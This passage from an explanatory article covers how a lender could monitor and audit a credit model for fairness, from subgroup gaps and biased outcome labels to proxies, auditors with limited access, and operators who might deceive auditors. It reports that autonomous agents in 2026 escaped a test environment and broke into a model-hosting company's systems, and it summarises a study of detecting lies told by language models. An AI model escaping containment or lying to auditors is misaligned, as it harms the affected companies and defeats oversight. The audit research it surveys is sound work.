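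The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to block it in the meantime, so lenders have to follow it unless the lawsuit succeeds. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the court's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027, and expects the losing side to appeal.

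## What good monitoring results leave unproved

Suppose the lender is honest, its statistics are sound and every panel on its dashboard is green. Its approval rates are then an exact record of the month's decisions, and its monitor would probably have raised an alarm if the gap between groups A and B had grown by much more than chance can explain. A red panel can also be good evidence, because one well-measured disparity is enough to establish that two groups fared differently. It is much harder to conclude from green panels that the model is fair or that its explanations are true, because there may be a fault in a group, an outcome or an input that nobody thought to check.

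### Groups within groups

Another lender has equal numbers of men and women in each of two racial groups, and these approval rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A monitor can find no gap between men and women, or between two races, even when women in group A are 40 percentage points less likely to get a loan than men in the same group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example of a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The paper also reports subgroup unfairness of this kind when standard machine learning methods were applied to real data.

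The lender in the running example could check every combination of characteristics, but the subgroups soon become small. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Even if the lender splits group B only by sex and four age bands, each of the eight subgroups will hold about 125 applicants a month, and each approval rate will have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

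Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a rich family of subgroups for disparities can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. They also prove that the search is equivalent to a familiar learning problem, so ordinary learning methods often work. They used simple regression to search over 18 protected attributes. The lender could similarly train a small model to predict approvals from protected attributes alone, identify the group with the lowest predictions, and check whether that group is approved less often in new decisions.

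Every imperfect model fails some subgroup, if only the one made up of the people it misjudged, so Kearns and colleagues limit their search to subgroups with a simple definition. Even then, a poor test can find problems that aren't there. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examined a common rule that flags a combination of characteristics when it fares worse than each characteristic alone. On synthetic data in which no characteristics interacted, the rule flagged an average of 66 out of 738 combinations. It can flag a combination simply because separate effects add up. If being a woman lowers the approval rate by 3 points and living in the countryside lowers it by 4, the rate for rural women is 7 points lower, which is worse than either effect alone.

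Rahul and colleagues instead compare each combination with the sum of its separate effects. Their method flagged 0.09 combinations per synthetic data set and found 84 per cent of the interactions they planted. When 13 open language models answered questions about 10,000 invented Indian personas, it flagged an average of 3 per cent of combinations, compared with 7.1 per cent under the usual rule. It would easily catch the four-cell example, where the separate effects are all zero and every cell is 20 points from the prediction. But it measures interaction rather than harm, and rural women who are 7 points down have lost the same number of loans whether or not the two effects interact.

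*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests counting only the part of a gap that noise cannot explain. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 5.6 to 18.4 counts as 5.6, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, though a cell can also score zero because it is small. The lender would do better to choose its cells in advance and pool a year of decisions. For a cell with 125 applicants a month, pooling cuts the margin of error to about 2.5 points. Some cells should probably be defined by circumstances as well as characteristics, as *CIFA* (2026) recommends for face analysis. For instance, older applicants might do badly only when they apply by phone.

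### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even a lender that learned the outcome of every denied applicant could be recording the wrong outcome. The best-known case is in American health care, where hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and closer monitoring. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained patients' medical records and their scores from one such algorithm, which did not use race as an input. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The health system automatically identified for its programme patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile.

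The algorithm predicted each patient's health costs for the coming year, and it did this about equally well for both races. These figures come from pages of the study reproduced by Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides:

| Average cost in the following year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
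| Patients in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Monitoring calibration by group would have revealed almost no problem with the cost-prediction model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

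To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The developer's choice of cost was defensible because costs are easy to measure, sicker people cost more on average, and one aim of the programme was to save money. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check. But total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money, because such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase some other kinds of spending.

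Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on other targets to see how much changing the target would reduce accuracy. The 3 per cent of patients ranked highest by a model of total cost accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, against 12.1 per cent for those ranked highest by a model of chronic illness. That was the largest difference they found on any outcome. The developer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

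Finding the fault required a second measure of need that the model had not learned to predict. The researchers used laboratory results, blood pressure readings and a count of chronic illnesses. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the illness count misses some of their conditions, and the true gap may be larger.

The lender could have the same problem. Suppose 20 per cent of borrowers in each group run into trouble. Staff offer payment holidays to half of these borrowers in group A but only a quarter in group B, and everyone who gets one avoids default. The log will contain default rates of 10 per cent for group A and 15 per cent for group B. A model trained on it can be perfectly calibrated in both groups and still rate group B as riskier because of how staff treated earlier borrowers. The lender could discover this by comparing how often borrowers in each group first miss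 a payment, which happens before staff step in.

More data can make this problem worse. For example, adding an input that predicts who gets a payment holiday would improve the model's accuracy against the log but increase its error about group B. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a programme identifies.

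### Zero attribution, same decisions

The lender's model does not receive the applicant's sex, so its attribution to sex is zero. Some writers define fairness as not using a protected characteristic. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* objects that any model that does not receive the characteristic meets this definition, even if its other inputs carry the same information.

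An attribution of zero to sex does not prove that a model treats men and women equally. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for using sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the new model made the same prediction for more than 98 per cent of people, and the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model was using marital status and family relationship in place of sex.

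Leaving a characteristic out can also change how a model treats the inputs that remain, an effect that Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call induced discrimination. Suppose biased records add 10 points to women's default rate, while part-time work really adds 2 points. Women are 80 per cent of part-time workers and 30 per cent of full-time workers. If a simple model knows only who works part-time, its estimate of the effect of part-time work is

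2 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 7 points

Part-time workers of either sex now score worse because of the bias against women. Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of the protected characteristic while preserving the influence of everything else. In the example, the lender would train the model with sex as an input, then give everybody the same value for sex when scoring them. The effect of part-time work would then be 2 points. Even if the lender used that model only for diagnosis, the difference between 7 and 2 would show how much of the effect of part-time work comes from the bias.

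An input that correlates with group membership may still be legitimate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes earlier legal scholarship on how criteria relevant to a sound decision can also be reliable stand-ins for group membership. A gap in outcomes between groups can't by itself show which role an input plays. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) found that race had an average attribution of only 0.010 in a model of census data, compared with 0.891 for education, but favourable predictions were 0.564 times as frequent in one racial group as in the other. They suggest that other inputs stood in for race. However, if the groups' incomes really differed, an accurate model would also produce a gap. Their tool also splits every characteristic into two groups, which suits race poorly.

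Lenders already look for such inputs. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but it isn't clear where to set thresholds that work for different groups. The paper proposes identifying the inputs that act as proxies and then adjusting them. To judge an input on its list, it would also help the lender to know whether the input predicts repayment within each group and whether another input would predict almost as well with a smaller gap.

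A large attribution to a protected characteristic doesn't prove harm either. Begley and colleagues also corrected their census model to narrow the gap between men and women. In the corrected model, sex and family relationship almost exactly cancelled out the effects of marital status and other inputs. Removing sex because of its large attribution would have reopened the gap. Using sex this way may still be unlawful.

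Some measures of discrimination give high readings even when characteristics such as age or sex have no effect on a model's predictions. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari classified all 200 German loan cases they tested as discriminatory. Yet when they varied age and sex, the lowest predicted chance of a favourable result averaged 94 per cent of the highest. Their formula averages the model's predictions over the altered versions of a person, then measures how uncertain that average is. A model that gave everybody a 50 per cent chance would therefore get the maximum score.

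### Two models, one log

Suppose every applicant with a short credit history also used a foreign identity document, and nobody else did. One model adds 0.20 to the score for a short history, and another adds 0.20 for a foreign document.

| Application | In the log? | Model that uses credit history | Model that uses the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, domestic document | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
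| Short history, foreign document | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Short history, domestic document | No | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Long history, foreign document | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The two models produce identical logs, so they have the same accuracy, approval rates and gaps between groups. More applications of the same kinds would not distinguish them, but running a model once on either of the bottom two rows would.

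The difference matters even though both models turn down the same people. The second model penalises a stand-in for national origin, so a notice that cites credit history would be false. That model would also deny a loan to the first immigrant who applies with a long credit history. Someone who has only the log cannot tell which model the lender has, though the lender can easily find out.

When two inputs are strongly correlated in the training data, chance may decide which one a model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio in lending data. If a model is trained 20 times, changing only the random starting point, income can rank as the most important input in about half the runs and the ratio in the other half. They prove that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no single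 ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP is unreliable for checking for proxies when inputs are correlated, and they recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models. Averaging would show what the lender's training process tends to produce, but it would not explain a particular denial, and neither would the remove-and-retrain test. An attribution can be faithful to the model that made the decision even if the attribution for the next model would differ. The lender should therefore repeat its proxy checks every time it retrains.

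A lender cannot answer every question about fairness by running its model, because some concern the applicant. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines an explanation method as fair if people who are alike in all relevant respects get explanations that do not depend on their group. Testing this means comparing the explanation a woman received with the one she would have received as a man, and no data set contains both. The lender can change the sex recorded on her form, but as a man she might also have had a different job and credit history. To estimate what would have differed, the lender would have to construct a plausible male counterpart, find a similar man in its records or defend a theory of how sex affects the other inputs. It cannot confirm from its logs that it did any of these correctly. The lender can therefore prove whether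 changing the recorded sex changes the score, but not whether her sex made a difference to her chances.

### Signals nobody suspects

The lender tested the identity document because someone suspected it. With images or text, a model may rely on a signal nobody has thought of, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same misleading signals as the training data, so measured accuracy stays high even when the model relies on them.

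Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal. Using sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85 per cent of predictions to that class. They also trained models that did not rely on the signal, for which the figure was below 10 per cent.

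The next table shows how similar each method's output for hand X-rays with a tag is to an explanation that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

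The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model did not. On dog photographs, simple gradients matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

These figures apply when the user looks at an image that contains the tag. On images without one, three of the four methods gave noticeably different explanations for the faulty and sound models, but an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot make that comparison.

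The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. These are the median answers for a faulty classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 3 | 3 |
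| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the only people who rejected the classifier were those who knew what to look for and were shown how important named concepts were to the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, on inputs that contain that signal.

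These results matter less for the lender's scoring model, which has four clearly named inputs, than for the language model that reads applicants' letters. Later research is also somewhat encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation methods do this. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for patterns that recur across many explanations, which a person reading them one at a time could easily miss. Its method identified three of the four planted signals that models had learned and described the fourth, wind, only vaguely as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models that had not learned a signal. But four signals is a small sample, and planted signals may be easier to find than natural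 ones.

*UNMASK* (2026) tests candidate signals in text using cases where the signal points to the wrong answer. Suppose the phrase "between jobs" is more common in letters from people who later defaulted. The lender takes old letters from people who repaid, and finds that its model predicts default for 30 per cent of those with the phrase and 12 per cent of those without it. The letters may differ in other ways, so the lender removes the phrase, runs the model again and sees whether the prediction changes. If everyone who used the phrase defaulted, the log contains no letters with the phrase from people who repaid, and the lender has to write some itself.

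## Checks from outside the operator's own monitoring

An honest lender can have any of those faults without knowing it. But an applicant, a regulator or a court cannot always assume the lender is honest, because a system can give an examiner answers or reasons that differ from those behind its real decisions. Rerunning the lender's statistics can't show whether it is honest, since the lender supplied the data. An audit, which is an examination by someone other than the operator, has to find evidence that does not depend on the lender's honesty.

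### Why one explanation cannot be checked alone

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote decision system to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and blames their shoes. The person can confirm that they are wearing those shoes and were turned away, but not that the shoes were the reason. Likewise, a loan applicant cannot tell from one denial and its explanation whether the lender used a forbidden input, because some rule that uses only permitted inputs would always fit both.

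A lender's explanation for denying an applicant looks false if the lender approved another applicant with the same income, debt, credit history and missed payments. Something other than those four inputs must have made the difference. It might be race, but the lender might also have changed its approval threshold between the two decisions, so both should come from the same period.

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard such pairs are to find. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data and treated four inputs as forbidden: age, employment, foreign-worker status, and sex combined with marital status. They swapped these values between real profiles. Swapping all four changed 4.25 per cent of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. At those rates, a tester would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second for a 99 per cent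 chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, which do not follow from its percentages.) Testing would take longer if the lender limited how many queries each user could send.

Finding no contradiction does not prove that there is none. The method also cannot expose a proxy. If the lender openly uses postcodes, both applicants in a pair must have the same postcode, so comparing them will never show that the postcode stands in for race.

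Applicants could instead pool the explanations they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that, like LIME's, describe how a model behaves near one case. An auditor can test such an explanation only if other people in the pool fall within the region it describes. Suppose each region covers a tenth of applicants on each input, and the inputs are unrelated. With four inputs, a region contains one applicant in 10,000, so a month's applications will include about one other person to compare. With 20 inputs, it contains one in 10²⁰, and no pool could be large enough.

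Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations of complex models this way, and that a third party needs more access to the model. Even explanations that pass the audit could mislead people in other ways. Their results do not cover Shapley values, which do not describe a definite region around the case.

### Two sources for the same decisions

Suppose a regulator requires the lender to provide a special interface for audits. The auditor submits applications and computes the four-fifths ratio from the answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor with no other source cannot establish that those answers match the lender's real decisions, however many queries it submits (*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, 2023).

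The proposed remedy is a second source of data that the lender does not control. For example, the auditor could recruit customers to share their applications and the decisions they received. The auditor would then submit the same details through the audit interface and count the decisions that differ.

Some mismatches will occur even when the operator is honest, because the sources rarely record exactly the same information. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring platform's audit interface has a field for gender but its public form does not, so the auditor guesses gender from first names. On French names, the guess is right 94.2 per cent of the time. An honest operator would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and more than 12 only about 3 per cent of the time, so the auditor can raise an alarm when there are more than 12.

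Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on US census data. Their model predicted high incomes for women 0.24 times as often as for men, while the simulated audit interface's answers just passed the four-fifths test. Comparing the two on 127 cases, out of a budget of 750 queries, detected the discrepancy 70 per cent of the time. More comparisons would detect it more often but leave fewer queries for measuring the ratio.

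The check assumes that the operator cannot recognise the auditor in the second source, and that the auditor estimates the rate of innocent mismatches from outside data, such as a census. If the operator supplied that rate, it could make any number of mismatches look normal.

An alarm shows that the sources differ, but not why. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok officially provides to researchers and what its users saw. Those discrepancies could reflect deceit or poor engineering. Similarly, the lender's audit interface might simply be running last year's model, which would still make it useless for judging this year's decisions.

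### Audits in which the operator cannot recognise the questions

Instead of looking for a second source, an auditor can hide which answers will count. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, do this in four steps:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate applications, say 10,000.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the full list of answers. If the lender changes an answer later, the code will no longer match.
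3. The auditor picks 1,000 of the applications at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones they are.
4. The auditor computes the gap between groups from the 1,000 answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the lender's first five answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts each number in the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends it to the lender. The lender can't read the encrypted numbers, but it can multiply each one by the answer in the same position and add up the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt.

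Retrieving each answer takes about a millisecond when the full list occupies 128 kibibytes, enough for roughly a million yes-or-no answers. The lender's audit would therefore need about a second for retrieval, plus 10,000 runs of the model. At the largest size tested, 8 gibibytes, each answer took 3.6 seconds. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 1,000 cases.

Hiding the sample does not by itself show that the answers match real decisions. The auditor therefore includes some cases whose real decisions it already knows, perhaps from volunteers. If there are k of these, and each has a probability q of looking ordinary to the lender, then

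chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers changed)ᵏ

A lender that does not know which answers an audit will sample must change a larger share of its answers to be confident of passing. In a calculation based on the COMPAS data, the share rises from 2.8 per cent in an ordinary audit to 5.6 per cent when the sample is hidden. With 50 known cases and q at 0.8, this increase raises the chance of detection from 68 to 90 per cent.

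| Data | Groups compared by | Ordinary audit | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS | Gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| Posts checked for hate speech | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Godinot and colleagues calculated these rates from their formulas and did not observe them in trials. They assume the operator wants to hide half of its gap and changes enough answers to be fairly sure of passing. An operator that changed fewer answers and accepted a higher risk of failing would be harder to catch. Detection is also poor when the gap is small or one group supplies few cases, and both were true of the hate-speech data.

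The candidate set matters as much as the cryptography. If it contains only applicants with long credit histories, a lender can pass the audit without cheating and still treat newer borrowers badly. The auditor should probably propose the set and include plenty of people from group B.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can also show that a figure came from a particular model without revealing the model. The lender commits to its model by publishing a code computed from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the lender could not find other weights that produce the same code. The lender then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each result, which is a file that lets anyone who checks it verify that the lender calculated the result correctly with the committed weights, while revealing almost nothing else.

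*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to give each applicant a personal certificate of fairness. The certificate states a distance, and anyone whose unprotected inputs are within that distance of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their sex or other protected characteristics. If changing only the recorded sex would change the decision, no distance qualifies. To save time, the system proves a distance that may be smaller than the largest one that qualifies, but never larger.

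*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does the same for LIME explanations. LIME relies on random variations of a case, so a lender could choose variations that give a convenient explanation. To prevent this, the lender commits to one random number in advance and the applicant supplies another, and the two together determine the variations. The proof then covers the model's output for each variation and the formula fitted to them.

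| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision as this applicant | Neural network with 10 hidden units | 1.17 minutes per applicant, on German loan data |
| ExpProof | The lender computed this explanation correctly | Neural network with 32 hidden units | Up to 1.5 minutes per explanation |

An applicant can check a 43.5-kilobyte certificate from the first system in seconds and a 13-kilobyte explanation from the second in 0.12 seconds. One server would need about 75 hours to prove all 3,000 of the lender's monthly denial explanations. LIME provides little information about an applicant far from the threshold, because every nearby variation gets the same decision. A version that explains the nearest case with the opposite decision takes 4.85 minutes per proof, or about ten days of server time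 for each month's denials.

These models are tiny, and the first system may not be practical for very large ones. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) greatly increased the scale by proving bounds on the fairness of a whole model instead of issuing a certificate for each person. It handled a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

However, a correctly calculated measure can still be the wrong one. The lender's model never receives the applicant's sex, so a FairProof certificate would show only how far the applicant is from the threshold. Every applicant could have a valid certificate while group B's approval rate was half of group A's. Similarly, the developer of the American hospital algorithm could have proved that it predicted costs about equally well for both races, even though cost was the wrong thing to predict.

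A proven explanation can mislead too. Yadav and colleagues say that a fully trustworthy explanation must also be faithful, stable and robust to manipulation, and their proof establishes none of these. The proof would not expose a model that someone had trained to produce innocent-looking explanations.

### How much access an auditor needs

All these methods leave the model and its records in the lender's hands. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more. They distinguish several levels of access, which would give the lender's auditor the following:

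| Access | What the auditor can see or do | What it could reveal about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send applications and read the answers | Gaps between groups, and the effect of changing an input |
| Grey-box | See some internal information as well | Patterns that the final answers conceal |
| White-box | Examine and alter the whole model | Rare failures, and which parts of the model cause them |
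| Outside-the-box | Read the code, documents, training data and internal tests | Faulty outcomes, and problems that staff already knew about |

They first argue that a complex model has far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor who can only send queries must guess where problems are, while one with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most. Queries also show that a failure exists but not what caused it, and explanation methods that rely on queries alone are often misleading.

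This argument is much stronger for the language model that reads applicants' letters than for the scoring model. The scoring model has four inputs with 100 possible values each, which makes 100 million possible applications. At a thousandth of a second each, an auditor could run them all in 28 hours. But the auditor would still need the lender's records to learn that staff had offered payment holidays to more borrowers in group A, which distorted the outcomes in the training data.

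Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the system responds to the auditor as it does to everyone else.

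In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what access, data and compute each contribute to an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could access, how many queries it had and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. For all but the smallest auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

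The second task was to detect when a developer had reported a model's response to a different case from the one the auditor submitted. The measure of success is the probability that a substituted answer looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. With predictions alone, the auditors reached about 0.50 however much data they had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers added about another 0.11, which brought the total to only about 0.7. The method of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also uses predictions alone, but this result doesn't contradict it because their auditor has a second source to compare the predictions with.

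The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table uses the same measure of success.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the auditors access to one layer improved their results more than giving them 30 times as much data. However, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie they had not trained on, even with the most data and full access. For some types, more access made the results worse.

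Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. By that logic, a regulator checking the lender's approval gap should ask for more applications before asking for the weights, while one that suspects false answers should ask for the weights first. The classifiers in the first two tasks were small, had five inputs and were trained on synthetic data, so the exact figures may not hold for a real lender.

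### Secrecy and privacy

Operators object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and personal data. A competitor with the lender's weights could copy the model, and the lender's logs contain thousands of people's debts and missed payments. Limiting auditors to queries does not remove the risk. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have used queries to extract training data from models and work out some of the models' characteristics.

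Casper and colleagues propose safeguards that would let auditors study a model without taking a copy of it. An auditor could develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then send them to the lender to run on the real ones. The auditor could also work in a secure room at the lender's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow, would add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that the remaining risk could be comparable to the risk from the lender's own employees, who may leave for a competitor.

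Remote testing still needs work because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the operator can object to a particular request and a third party settles the dispute. Privacy is also a problem, since the applicants in the log are not party to any agreement between the lender and its auditor. Replacing names with codes and keeping the records on the lender's servers would help, but an unusual combination of income, debt and postcode can still identify someone.

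An auditor who works on site can still have too little access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.
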